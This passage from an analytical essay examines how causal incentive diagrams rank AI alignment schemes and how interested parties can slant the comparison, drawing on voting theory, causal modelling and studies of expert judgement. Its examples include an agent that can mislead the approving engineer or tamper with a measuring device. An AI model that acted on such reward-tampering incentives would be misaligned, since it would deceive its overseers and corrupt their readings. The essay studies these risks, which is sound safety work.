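A verdict that depends on how finely someone draws the diagram might still settle down as the diagram gets more detailed. The closest theorems are about actual causation, which is whether one particular event caused another. They concern events that have happened, so they do not apply directly to incentives.

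In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes under the definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle leaves only Suzy's throw as a cause, which is the answer most people would give.

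Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that such additions can switch the answer between yes and no without end, even when every addition is conservative. An addition is conservative if the original variables still behave in the same way however anyone sets them.

The construction starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both happened. The analyst adds a variable that is normally on, and assumes that B would not have happened if this variable had been off and A had not happened. A now counts as a cause of B, because the definition allows the analyst to imagine the variable switched off. The analyst then adds a second variable that normally copies the first, and assumes that B also would not happen if A happened while the two variables differed. This blocks the argument that made A a cause, so A no longer counts as one. The analyst can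 repeat the cycle with another pair of variables.

The switching depends on imagining abnormal situations. Halpern ranked situations by how normal they are and ruled out any less normal than what happened. He also assumed that it is abnormal for a new variable to depart from its usual behaviour. Under these conditions, adding variables can change whether a single variable's value counts as a cause from yes to no, but never from no to yes. For a cause made up of several variables, the answer can still go from no to yes and back to no, as he showed with an example of two scanners recording a vote. He calls the assumption about normality strong, though he thinks it may often be reasonable in practice.

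A short argument shows that the path test moves in the opposite direction. Suppose every arrow in a diagram stands for a real effect, and someone adds variables conservatively. Each old effect must still travel along some chain of arrows, so every old path survives in some form. New paths can appear, as one does between A and B in Halpern's construction. Adding variables can therefore turn "no incentive" into "possible incentive" but cannot turn it back. (Splitting a merged variable can remove a path, as it did with the display and the sensor, because it replaces an old variable.)

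A critic can exploit this by adding a far-fetched condition under which the agent's action would affect the reward. The path test treats that path like any other. Asking whether the condition is normal would help, but Halpern and Hitchcock warn that judgements of normality give the modeller even more freedom. A modeller can make any causal claim false in the model by choosing what counts as normal. They suggest basing these judgements on something outside the model, such as how often a thing happens, what an institution's policies require or how a mechanical part is supposed to work.

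### Signs of a slanted diagram and legitimate objections

Halpern and Hitchcock compare the modeller to a lawyer arguing that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer has to be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer has to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the choice of variables as partly subjective. A traffic engineer might blame an accident on the design of the road and a sociologist might blame the nearby pub, and both can be reasonable. But once the modeller has chosen the variables, the effects of changing one of them are a matter of fact.

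The best way to object to a diagram is therefore to name a change that someone could make and predict what would follow. To argue that e1 belongs, a critic could propose giving engineers two versions of the same bad plan, one plain and one persuasive, and checking whether the persuasive one gets more approval. Some links need no experiment because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, causal relationships often follow directly from how the designers set up an agent and its objective. The company can look up whether the engineer signs off before the reading arrives (e3) and whether it retrains the predictor on the agent's plans (e4).

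A critic can also object to the values a variable may take. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck door that opens only if pushed hard, and an alarm that goes off if the door is pushed at all. A variable with two values, for a hard push or none, is enough to explain the door but not the alarm. Similarly, if the device's condition can only be "working" or "blocked", an agent that can shift the calibration slightly seems to have no effect on it, and e2 drops out of the diagram.

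A critic has a serious objection to a diagram if they can name a missing variable that would change the ranking. Saying only that the diagram leaves things out is a weak objection, because every diagram does. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer should be able to attack a model if the answer keeps changing as variables are added, and that an answer that stops changing is a strong reason to accept the model.

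Several patterns should make a reader suspicious before any of this work begins:

- The rivals' reward processes have several nodes each and the favoured scheme's has one.
- A link is missing because of a safeguard that the favoured scheme has only on paper, while the rivals are drawn without safeguards they could easily add.
- The list of unwanted variables contains something only a rival could influence, and nothing comparable for the favoured scheme.
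- The analyst chose the test or the list after seeing the results.

Any of these is a reason to look for a specific objection. For example, in the discussion of the 2019 paper, a reader asked what stops the counterfactual oracle from manipulating the machine that scores its answer. The authors agreed that their argument for the oracle holds only if there is no arrow from the answer to that machine.

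## When interested parties supply the diagrams

A company worried about slanted diagrams could take each one from a different organisation, so that nobody controls more than one. Suppose the water company gets its five diagrams from five outside suppliers, and each supplier wants the schemes to finish in the order given by the diagram it believes. A supplier may still do better by submitting a diagram it does not believe. A theorem from voting theory shows that almost no rule for combining the diagrams can prevent this when three or more schemes can win.

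### One omitted link

The company compares O with F first, then compares the winner with A. With honest diagrams, F beats O three to two, and A then beats F four to one. A's win is the worst result for G3's supplier, whose diagram ranks A last.

G3's supplier can get a better result by leaving out e2, the link from the agent's action to the measuring device. Without e2, O has no serious incentive and F has only its minor one. A still has one serious incentive, because the agent can mislead the engineer.

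| | Honest G3 | G3 without e2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links | e1, e2, e3 | e1, e3 |
| Ranking | F, O, A | O, F, A |
| O against F | F wins 3–2 | O wins 3–2 |
| Winner against A | A beats F 4–1 | O beats A 3–2 |
| Verdict | A | O |

The supplier gives up its favourite in the first round to get its second choice instead of its last. It could not have made F win, because the other four diagrams all rank A above F. An auditor who checks whether suppliers overrate their own favourites would miss this, because the altered diagram makes F look worse against O.

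The same omission also helps the supplier under other rules. With honest diagrams, A wins the Borda count with 6 points to O's 5 and F's 4, and the omission raises O to a tie with A. Under plurality, O and A tie with two first places each when the diagrams are honest, and the omission gives O one more.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975, that this problem is close to universal. Their theorem concerns combining rules that meet three conditions:

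- The rule takes one ranking from each supplier and always names a single winner, without using chance.
- At least three schemes can win.
- Each supplier may hold, and submit, any ranking of the schemes.

**Any such rule is either dictatorial or open to manipulation.** A rule is dictatorial if one particular supplier always gets its first choice among the schemes that can win. It is open to manipulation if some supplier would gain by submitting a false ranking in at least one situation. Endriss (2019) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that the theorem depends on the number of possible winners, so adding schemes that can never win does not bring a rule under it.

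The proof first shows that a strategy-proof rule's choice between O and A can depend only on how the suppliers rank those two, which is close to Arrow's independence condition. Suppose one supplier changes its ranking but keeps O and A in the same order, and the winner changes from O to A. If the supplier ranks O above A, it would gain by submitting the old ranking when the new one is its true ranking. If it ranks A above O, it would gain by submitting the new ranking when the old one is its true ranking. In both cases the rule is not strategy-proof. Strategy-proofness also implies that a scheme cannot win if every supplier ranks the same rival above it, provided that every scheme can win in some situation.

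Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, completes the proof with what he calls blocking coalitions. A group of suppliers is blocking if no scheme can win when the whole group ranks the same rival above it. All the suppliers together are blocking, and if they divide into two groups, exactly one of the groups is blocking. The key step is that if groups C and D are both blocking, so are the suppliers who belong to both. Suppose they were not. Then everyone outside the overlap would form a blocking group. Now let the suppliers submit these rankings:

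| Supplier belongs to | Ranking |
|---|---|
| both C and D | A, O, F |
| D only | O, F, A |
| C only | F, A, O |
| neither | F, O, A |

Everyone in C ranks A above O, so O cannot win. Everyone in D ranks O above F, so F cannot win. Everyone outside the overlap ranks F above A, so A cannot win. But the rule must produce a winner, so the overlap must be blocking after all.

Therefore, whenever a blocking group is divided in two, one of the parts is blocking. If we keep dividing the blocking part, we eventually reach a single supplier who is blocking alone. Only this supplier's favourite scheme can win, so the supplier is a dictator.

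Gibbard's own proof relies on Arrow's theorem. According to Vlek's (2009) summary in *Allan Gibbard*, Gibbard uses the strategy-proof rule to construct a combined ranking and shows that this ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

The theorem does not show how often a supplier could gain. It also assumes the supplier knows everyone else's ranking, which Grossi calls unrealistic in general but reasonable for a small committee. Five suppliers are a small committee, and if the company circulates drafts for comment, whoever submits last knows the other four rankings. Grossi notes that under the Borda count with a fixed way of breaking ties, any false ranking that could help a supplier with no information about the others could also hurt that supplier. Some voting rules make a successful lie hard to compute, but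 this offers little protection here, because three schemes have only six strict rankings and a supplier can try them all by hand.

### Which comparisons the theorem covers

The theorem matters when each diagram comes from someone who cares which scheme wins and is free to redraw it, as might happen if the inventors of A, O and F each supplied one. It describes what one supplier can achieve by changing one diagram's ranking while the others stay fixed. If a neutral analyst draws all five diagrams, nobody has a motive to misstate one, so the theorem gives no reason for concern. The theorem also doesn't cover a proponent who picks the whole set, who can get the desired verdict from diagrams that are all honest.

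If the company collects something other than rankings, such as a total count, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, but a more general theorem about game forms does. Gibbard (1973) derived the voting result from it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. A game form is any procedure in which the outcome depends on what each participant does, whether that means submitting a ranking, a list of counts or a whole diagram. An action is dominant for a participant if it serves their goals at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, uses no chance and guarantees everyone a dominant action whatever their preferences, then one participant can force any of the outcomes.

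The general theorem does not mention honesty. Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which action is honest, so manipulation is undefined until someone adds that specification. The honest ranking is the supplier's true ranking, but the honest diagram is less clear because several diagrams can express the same belief, as the different ways of splitting G5's device do. An auditor could not call any of these diagrams a lie, but the supplier's best choice among them may still depend on what other suppliers submit.

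### Whether suppliers can produce every ranking

The theorem requires that every ranking be possible. Causal diagrams might fail this test, since the same few links determine all three schemes' positions. In the water company's example they pass it:

| Links present | Ranking |
|---|---|
| e1 | O, F, A |
| e2 | A, F, O |
| e1, e4 | O, A, F |
| e2, e4 | A, O, F |
| e1, e2, e3 | F, O, A |
| e1, e2, with the device split in two | F, A, O |

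The last ranking depends on how the analyst draws the device. If the device is a single node, F can come first only when A and O both have serious incentives. O then has exactly one such incentive and A has at least one, so A can tie with O but cannot beat it. If the company insists on a single node and settles ties between A and O in O's favour, only five rankings are possible and the theorem no longer applies. If it settles those ties in A's favour, the sixth ranking is possible again.

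*Dictatorial Domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 1999) proves that with three alternatives, dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule exactly when all six rankings are possible, so ruling out even one ranking allows other strategy-proof rules. The proof assumes that an alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first. If one ranking is missing, some alternative always has the same runner-up when it comes first. Here, O always comes second when F comes first. Under the paper's construction for two suppliers, the first supplier's favourite wins unless it is F, in which case the second supplier chooses between F and O.

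Under this rule the second supplier picks the better of two schemes, so it has no reason to lie. The first supplier gets its favourite or, if its favourite is F, possibly its second choice, and in that case no false ranking would get it F instead. The rule is strategy-proof and technically not a dictatorship, but the first supplier decides everything except the choice between F and O. All five suppliers could vote on that choice and still have no reason to lie, though this would spread the power only slightly.

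This escape is harder when more schemes are compared. With M alternatives, Aswal and colleagues construct a set of only 4M − 6 rankings for which every strategy-proof rule is still dictatorial. For the eleven schemes that Hubinger compared, that would be 38 of almost 40 million possible rankings. Not every set of 38 has this effect, but evidence may rule out most rankings and still leave the problem in place.

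Evidence helps more if it makes the remaining rankings single-peaked, which means that the schemes can be arranged in a line so that each supplier likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Suppose company records show that nobody retrains the predictor on the agent's plans, so e4 is absent, and every supplier accepts that the agent can either mislead the engineer or reach the device. F then never comes last, so the rankings are single-peaked with the schemes in the order A, F, O.

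Grossi proves that the median rule is strategy-proof for an odd number of suppliers with single-peaked rankings. The rule places each supplier's favourite on the line and picks the middle one. Without e4, G1 and G2 both become O, F, A, so the five favourites in order are A, A, F, O, O, and F wins. By misreporting its favourite, a supplier who favours A can move the median only towards O, which it likes even less than F. However, the company must first settle the facts that make the rankings single-peaked. In this case it must rule out e4, the one disputed link that counts against F, so F's proponent has a strong interest in how the company settles it.

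These escapes also assume that suppliers want whatever their honest diagrams favour, but restricting the diagrams does not restrict what suppliers want. Suppose the first supplier under the two-supplier rule is a firm that sells predictors. For commercial reasons it prefers F, then A, then O, although no permitted diagram gives that ranking. If the second supplier prefers F to O, the firm should submit a diagram that puts F first. If the second supplier prefers O to F, that diagram would lead to O, the firm's worst result, so the firm should put A first instead. The firm therefore has no dominant action, and Gibbard's general theorem applies even though the company allows only five rankings. Evidence about the links thus protects the comparison much less when suppliers have a product to sell than when they care about the truth.

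### Other ways out and their costs

The company could compare only two schemes and decide by majority vote. A supplier who switches sides can then only help the scheme it likes less. Grossi shows that for an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only strategy-proof rule that always names one winner and treats all voters alike and both options alike. But someone has to choose the two schemes, and in the example that choice decides the verdict, because O beats A, A beats F and F beats O. The protection also depends on using rankings, since under a total count G5's supplier would still gain by splitting the device.

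Another way out is for the company to draw one of the five diagrams at random and adopt the scheme that ranks first on it. O and A would each have a 40% chance of winning, and F would have 20%. G3's supplier would no longer gain by leaving out e2, because that would move F's 20% to O. The company could also draw two schemes at random and choose the one that ranks higher on a majority of the five diagrams. Each pair has a different winner, so each scheme would have a one in three chance. Under this method, omitting e2 would make O beat F and leave F with no chance.

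In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) describes both lotteries and calls them unattractive. He proves that every strategy-proof rule that combines strict rankings with chance is a random mixture of rules that only one voter can influence and rules that confine the result to a fixed pair of options. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis to procedures where participants submit something other than a ranking, such as a diagram.

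If the company draws two schemes by lot, it might draw A and F and end up with one of them even if all five diagrams ranked O first. Gibbard shows that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below another must amount to choosing a dictator by lot and adopting the dictator's favourite. Even then, if two suppliers have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much, both would rather have that second choice for certain than an even chance between their favourites.

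A lottery over diagrams is especially hard to defend for a safety decision because a false diagram has the same chance of deciding the matter as a true one. Equal chances make more sense in an election, where drawing a ballot at random is fair to each voter. The company could give more credible suppliers better odds without creating a reason to lie, but it would have to set the odds before seeing any diagrams. If the odds depended on how plausible a diagram looked, suppliers would have a reason to submit more plausible ones.

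The remaining option is to allow several winners. Whether a supplier gains from a false ranking then depends on how it compares sets of schemes. Grossi describes an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Under plurality without a tie-break, O and A win jointly if all the diagrams are honest, but O wins alone if G3's supplier omits e2. The supplier gains from the omission if it is a pessimist, because A was the worse winner, but not if it is an optimist, because O was already the better one.

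The Duggan–Schwartz theorem shows that this is a general problem. It applies to any rule for three or more schemes that treats all suppliers alike and allows each scheme to be the sole winner in some situation. Under such a rule, an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain from a false ranking, unless every supplier's favourite is always among the winners. In the water company's case, a rule that always included every supplier's favourite would name all three schemes.

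The company can still install only one of the joint winners. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties can be manipulated without considering how the ties will be broken. If the water company uses a fixed procedure to pick one of the tied schemes, the rule and the procedure together produce a single winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If it picks by lot, Gibbard's results on rules that involve chance apply.

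## Choosing which diagrams count

A proponent who decides which diagrams go on the list can steer the comparison without misstating any of them. When the water company compares only A and O, O wins three to two because of G1, G2 and G3. A's proponent can reverse this result by adding two diagrams that favor A or removing two of the three that favor O.

### Additions, removals and copies

Adding two more copies of G4 gives A a four-to-three win, and the copies can look like different diagrams. A treatment plant has many instruments, so one analyst could draw a diagram about the chlorine gauge and another about the turbidity meter. In both, as in G4, the agent can tamper with the device and none of the other disputed links exists.

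Removing any two of G1, G2 and G3 gives A a two-to-one win, and the proponent has a reasonable argument for each removal. Each scheme gets the same count on G1 as on G2, so one of the two seems redundant. G3 contains three of the four disputed links, so the proponent can easily call it far-fetched for having so much go wrong at once.

An auditor who searches the list for copies would miss a more careful proponent of A, who could add two new diagrams instead of copying G4. One has e2 and e4, and differs from G4 on the factual question of whether the company retrains the predictor on the agent's plans. The other has e1 and e2 and splits the device into sensor and log. With it, the proponent concedes that the engineer can be misled. The two diagrams rank the three schemes differently from G4 and from each other, but both put A above O, so A wins four to three.

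A proponent can also get the result by leaving out some diagrams, without any copying or splitting. The four disputed links allow sixteen combinations. With the device drawn as one node, O ranks above A in six of them, A ranks above O in two, and the schemes tie in eight. Including all sixteen therefore favors O by six to two. But a list of eleven, with both of A's combinations, one of O's and all eight ties, looks thorough and favors A by two to one.

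Suppose O leads A by *m* diagrams under pairwise majority. Adding a diagram that ranks A higher cuts the lead by one, as does removing a diagram that ranks O higher, so the schemes tie after *m* such changes and A wins after *m* + 1. Redrawing a diagram so that A moves above O cuts the lead by two, because O loses a vote and A gains one, so A wins after *m*/2 + 1 redrawn diagrams, rounded down. To overcome a lead of five, A's proponent would need six additions or removals, or three redrawn diagrams. Redrawing takes fewer changes, but it alters a claim about the world that someone might check, while adding a copy of an existing diagram makes no new claim.

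A proponent of A can put it ahead of O by adding diagrams as long as at least one defensible diagram ranks A above O. Removing diagrams works only if such a diagram is already on the list. A longer list with the same split takes more changes to overturn, but this is little protection against someone who can copy a diagram in a minute. If O leads by 60 diagrams to 40, for example, the proponent has to add 21.

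Other combining rules respond differently. With only two schemes, plurality and the Borda count give the same result as pairwise majority, but the remaining rules do not:

| Rule | Result with the original five diagrams | Smallest change that makes A win |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | O wins 3–2 | add two copies of G4, or remove two of G1, G2 and G3 |
| Total count | tie, 4–4 | add one copy of G4, or remove any one of G1, G2 and G3 |
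| Worst case | tie, 2–2 | remove G3 |
| Unanimity | undecided | remove G1, G2 and G3 |

Under the worst-case rule, A's score of two comes from G3 alone and O's comes from G5 alone. Removing G3 lowers A's score to one, so A wins. O's proponent could likewise make O win by removing G5. Adding copies of a diagram has no effect, because they don't change the worst score. But if A's proponent adds a new diagram that splits the device into sensor, transmitter and log, O's score rises to three and A wins. Adding a diagram can never improve a scheme's own worst-case score, so it helps a proponent only if it worsens the rival's.

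Under unanimity, adding a diagram can block a verdict but never create one, because a new diagram cannot make the existing ones agree. A verdict for A would require removing all three of O's diagrams, while a verdict for O would require only two removals. Someone who wants a particular scheme adopted will therefore find unanimity hard to exploit, but someone who wants no decision can exploit it very easily with a single dissenting diagram.

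### Control by adding or deleting voters

Voting theorists call this kind of steering electoral control. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced the idea in 1992. They imagined a chair who cannot change anyone's vote but can change who votes, which options are on the ballot or how the election is divided into stages. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives the example of a teacher who hands out course evaluations on a day when some dissatisfied students are absent.

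In the formal problem of control by adding voters, an election has a set of registered voters, and the chair may add up to *k* more from a set of unregistered ones. In control by deleting voters, the chair may remove up to *k* registered voters. In a comparison of alignment schemes, the registered voters are the diagrams on the list, and the unregistered voters are the defensible diagrams left off it.

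The theory assumes that the chair knows how everyone will vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this for groups such as a university department, where most people know one another's positions after long discussions. The assumption fits diagrams better than it fits people, because anyone with a diagram and the list of unwanted variables can use the path test to find out how that diagram ranks the schemes before deciding whether to include it.

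Constructive control means making a chosen option the sole winner, and destructive control means preventing an option from being the sole winner. Destructive control often takes fewer changes. When O leads A by *m* diagrams, adding *m* diagrams that favor A is enough to stop O from winning outright, but A needs *m* + 1 to win. The difference can matter more with three schemes. If the company admits F and uses the Borda count, A wins with 6 points to O's 5 and F's 4. Adding one copy of G3 ties all three at 6 points, which is enough to stop A from winning outright. A second copy makes F the sole winner, with 8 points to O's 7 and A's 6, so F moves from last place to first without anyone changing a diagram.

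Hemaspaandra and colleagues also state that a rule allows constructive control by adding voters exactly when it allows destructive control by deleting them. They leave out the proof because it is easy. If adding some voters makes an option win, then removing them from the enlarged election stops it from winning. For the water company, this means that whether a change counts as adding or removing diagrams depends on which list came first, which gives an advantage to whoever writes the first draft. If A's proponent drafts the seven-diagram list with the extra copies of G4, O's proponent has to ask for deletions and may look like the one who is tampering.

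### Rules that are hard to control

A rule is immune to a type of control if that control can never succeed. Few rules are immune to changes in who votes, so researchers have asked how hard it is for the chair to work out which changes to make. They call a rule vulnerable if a computer can always quickly determine whether control is possible, and resistant if the problem is NP-hard. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem stays fast on every case as the election grows.

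Results for adding and deleting voters come out the same way for each of these rules:

| Rule | Making a chosen option win | Stopping an option from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Condorcet (the winner must beat every rival by pairwise majority) | hard | easy |
| Approval (each voter approves or rejects each option) | hard | easy |
| Borda count | hard | easy |
| Schulze | hard | hard |

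The first three rows come from the 1992 paper and from Hemaspaandra and colleagues. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, collect the results for the Borda count. The Schulze rule compares options through chains of pairwise victories. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, list it as resistant to both kinds of control and mention that the Wikimedia Foundation and several branches of the Pirate Party use it.

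Under the Borda count, stopping a scheme from winning is easier than making it win because the chair can consider one rival at a time. For each rival, the chair adds the available diagrams that most help that rival against the scheme, then checks whether the rival catches up. To make a scheme win, the chair must get it past every rival at once, and a diagram that helps it against one rival may strengthen another.

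*Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe, 2008) describes a mixture of plurality and approval voting that resists 19 of 22 types of control. Picking a rule from this literature would not solve an organisation's problem, because resistance describes how hard control becomes as elections get large. A dozen diagrams have only 4,095 possible non-empty selections, and a laptop can try them all under any of these rules in less than a second. Allowing copies of diagrams adds little difficulty. With two schemes, a proponent only has to count the diagrams that favour each. Three schemes have six strict rankings, so a proponent who may add up to ten diagrams has only 8,008 combinations of rankings to consider. This is consistent with the formal results. According to the table that Zhou and colleagues compile, controlling a Borda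 election by adding or deleting votes becomes tractable when either the votes or the candidates are few.

Hardness might matter if software generated thousands of diagrams for dozens of schemes. Even then, it would only mean that some cases are hard, and a proponent needs to solve only one case, which may not be a hard one.

### Duplicates in climate models

Nobody has measured how much duplicates distort a comparison of alignment schemes, but climate scientists face the same problem when they combine projections from models that are not independent. According to *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate-model output for machine learning, one model has up to 97 runs while others have a single run, and models from different institutes share parts. ACCESS-CM2, for example, uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler,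 2010) used two methods to estimate how many independent models a set of 24 was equivalent to, and found the number to be much smaller than 24. The overlap was not limited to models from the same research centre, so removing those duplicates would not have eliminated it.

Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2021), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, show how the choice of models can change a conclusion. Their main analysis used 13 models, chosen to avoid including several versions of the same one. They then repeated it with all 24 models that had the necessary data. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the median estimate of warming by the end of the century, measured from a recent baseline, rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 degrees. But the probability of exceeding 2 degrees above the preindustrial average rose from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the eleven extra models were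 not close relatives of the original 13, so duplication may not explain the whole rise. The result is still a warning for anyone ranking alignment schemes, because a small shift in the balance of diagrams can move one scheme ahead of another and reverse the verdict.

Asking many AI systems to draw or judge the diagrams would not guarantee variety either. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) put fifteen cases to a panel of sixteen AI models. On average, the panel's answers were as diverse as those of 1.69 independent voices. A single model run repeatedly on the same case reached 1.43, so the other fifteen models added little variety.

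### Weighting diagrams by plausibility

An obvious response is to weight each diagram by how likely it is to be true, instead of counting them all equally. Adding copies of a diagram then doesn't change the result, because the copies express one claim and can share one weight. If G4's claim has a weight of 30%, it contributes 30% whether the list contains one drawing of it or ten.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a copy. G4 and G5 are clear duplicates, but G1 and G2 differ on a fact that happens not to affect the ranking. If each group of copies gets equal weight, O wins three to one when the company merges G4 and G5 but keeps G1 and G2 apart. The schemes tie at two each when it merges G1 and G2 but keeps G4 and G5 apart.

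Weights on the links avoid some of this trouble. Let Q be the situation in which the agent can reach the device but the engineer does not see the reading before approving, which means that e2 is present and e3 is absent. With the device drawn as one node, A ranks above O exactly when Q holds and the engineer cannot be misled. O ranks above A exactly when the engineer can be misled and Q does not hold. In every other case they tie. A therefore wins a weighted majority if

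P(Q and not e1) > P(e1 and not Q).

Adding P(Q and e1) to both sides gives

**P(Q) > P(e1).**

The comparison between A and O depends only on whether Q is more likely than a misled engineer, even if the links are not independent. The weighted total count gives the same answer, because A's expected number of serious incentives is lower than O's exactly when Q is more likely.

The formula also shows that an unweighted list of diagrams has implicit weights. Weighting the original five diagrams equally amounts to assuming a 60% chance that the engineer can be misled and a 40% chance of Q. Adding two copies of G4 changes these figures to 43% and 57%, which is hard to defend because nobody has learned anything new about the engineer or the device.

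The weights usually have to come from experts. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever possibilities they are shown, an effect they call partition dependence. They attribute it to people starting from equal probabilities and adjusting too little for what they know. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, report an experiment in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study such judgements professionally, estimated how large the society would be in five years. When "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges, the median probability they gave it was 12%. When the same possibility was divided into four of the five ranges, the total was 27%.

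Knowledge reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. They were given four ranges, and either one or three of them covered that outcome. For an unfamiliar Jakarta index, the median estimate was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four ranges would give. For the familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%. Experts on a treatment plant probably know when the engineer sees the reading. They know much less about what a future agent could do to the device, so the list they see is likely to influence that judgement more.

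Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a related set of experiments in which only the wording of a question suggested how to divide the possibilities. With 603 people, they found the effect in three of four studies, mostly weaker than in the original, but not in the study where people chose between payments instead of stating a probability. The replication supports the general idea, though it did not test lists of possibilities like the ones Fox and Clemen used.

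This bias can bring copies back in after weighting has supposedly removed them. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a combination of the support for an event and a prior belief, with the aim of reducing partition dependence. As an invented example along these lines, suppose an expert's true belief in G4's claim is 45%, and the stated weight is halfway between that belief and an equal split over the listed diagrams. The weight on G4's claim then depends on the list:

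| Diagrams shown to the expert | Equal split | Stated weight on G4's claim |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G3, G4 | 1 in 4 | 35% |
| The original five | 2 in 5 | 42.5% |
| The original five and two copies of G4 | 4 in 7 | 51% |

In the last row, A wins, although the expert thinks O should. The same two copies reverse the verdict, just as they do when each diagram gets one vote.

Removing a diagram can have a similar effect. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe earlier experiments in which people judged why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left some causes off the list, only part of those causes' probability moved to "all other causes", and the rest went to the causes still listed. If A's proponent persuades the company to merge G3 into "other possibilities", some of G3's weight may shift to G4.

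Asking about links instead of diagrams has the same problem. An expert who knows nothing and answers 50% to each yes-or-no question gives e1 a probability of 50%. If the answers about e2 and e3 are independent, Q gets 25%, and O wins. But if the company asks about Q directly, the same expert says 50%, and the schemes tie.

Evidence could replace some of this guesswork. Climate scientists have tried weighting models by how well they reproduce past climate, a practice whose merits are disputed, as Sansom and colleagues describe. Some methods gave reliable projections in tests that treated one model's output as the real climate. Critics reply that all the models share limitations, so these tests show less than they seem to, and that past accuracy may not carry over to very different conditions. If the weights don't reflect true skill, equal weights may do better. The concern about different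 conditions is especially serious for alignment schemes, since a diagram without e2 may be right for today's agents but wrong for more capable ones.

Like the path test, plausibility weights ignore how strong an incentive is, so a 60% chance of a trivial incentive to flatter the engineer counts for more than a 40% chance of a strong incentive to falsify the readings. A's proponent could fairly object to that. But accounting for strength would require another set of numbers, which would again raise the question of who supplies them.

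The worst-case and unanimity rules have no natural way to use weights, because under them a diagram either counts or does not. A company that uses one of these rules has to decide how plausible a diagram must be to count. If experts give G3 a probability of 8%, a 5% cut-off keeps the worst-case comparison tied, while a 10% cut-off excludes G3 and makes A the winner.

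## Choosing which rival schemes are compared

Suppose the water company keeps its original five diagrams and lets nobody add, drop or redraw one. A's proponent can still choose which schemes are ranked. The crudest method is to leave out the scheme that would win. If the company never considers O, A faces only F and wins by four diagrams to one. A proponent can usually find a respectable reason for an omission, such as cost or the lack of a working prototype. The choice is also wide, since the eleven schemes that Hubinger compared can form 2,036 different sets of two or more.

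Someone who knows the field will probably notice if a rival scheme is missing, but an added scheme is harder to object to because a longer list looks more thorough. Voting theorists have a condition that adding an option must not change the order of the others, but they often use the same name for a different condition.

### Two conditions with one name

Two conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Arrow's condition applies when the menu of schemes is fixed but the diagrams' rankings change. It requires the combined ranking of A and O to depend only on how each diagram ranks A against O. Menu independence requires that adding or removing a third scheme not change the combined ranking of A and O, as long as the diagrams' rankings stay the same. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) distinguishes a fixed-candidate condition, which is Arrow's, from a variable-candidate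 condition, which also applies when two elections have different candidates.

The Borda count violates both conditions. With all three schemes on the menu, A has 6 points, O has 5 and F has 4. Suppose the company then finds that it will never retrain the predictor on the agent's plans, so e4 disappears from G1 and G2. F moves from third to second in both diagrams, and the scores become F 6, O 5 and A 4. O has overtaken A, although every diagram still ranks the two as it did before. This violates Arrow's condition, since a fact about F's training data has changed the order of two schemes that don't use the predictor. Menu independence fails even without a new fact, because removing F from the original menu turns A's 6–5 lead over O into a 3–2 defeat.

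Arrow himself caused some of the confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that it is natural to imagine everyone's preferences staying the same while only the list of candidates shrinks, so the example does not seem to illustrate his condition. In *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, Blin (1976) credits Paramesh Ray's 1973 note in Econometrica with clarifying how Arrow's condition relates to others with similar names.

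For rules that use only rankings, menu independence is stronger than Arrow's condition. If each diagram ranks A and O the same way in two profiles, removing all the other schemes makes the profiles identical, so the rule must then order A and O the same way in both. Under menu independence, removing those schemes does not change the order of A and O in either profile. The rule must therefore have ordered A and O the same way in both original profiles, as Arrow's condition requires.

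The reverse does not hold. A company that follows G4 when it compares two schemes and G1 when it compares three would satisfy Arrow's condition on any one menu. But A would beat O when only those two are compared, and O would beat A once F is added.

Rules that use counts, such as total count, can satisfy menu independence and still violate Arrow's condition. Each scheme's total comes from its own paths, so adding another scheme can't change it. But splitting G5's device into more nodes can move A ahead of O without changing their order in any diagram.

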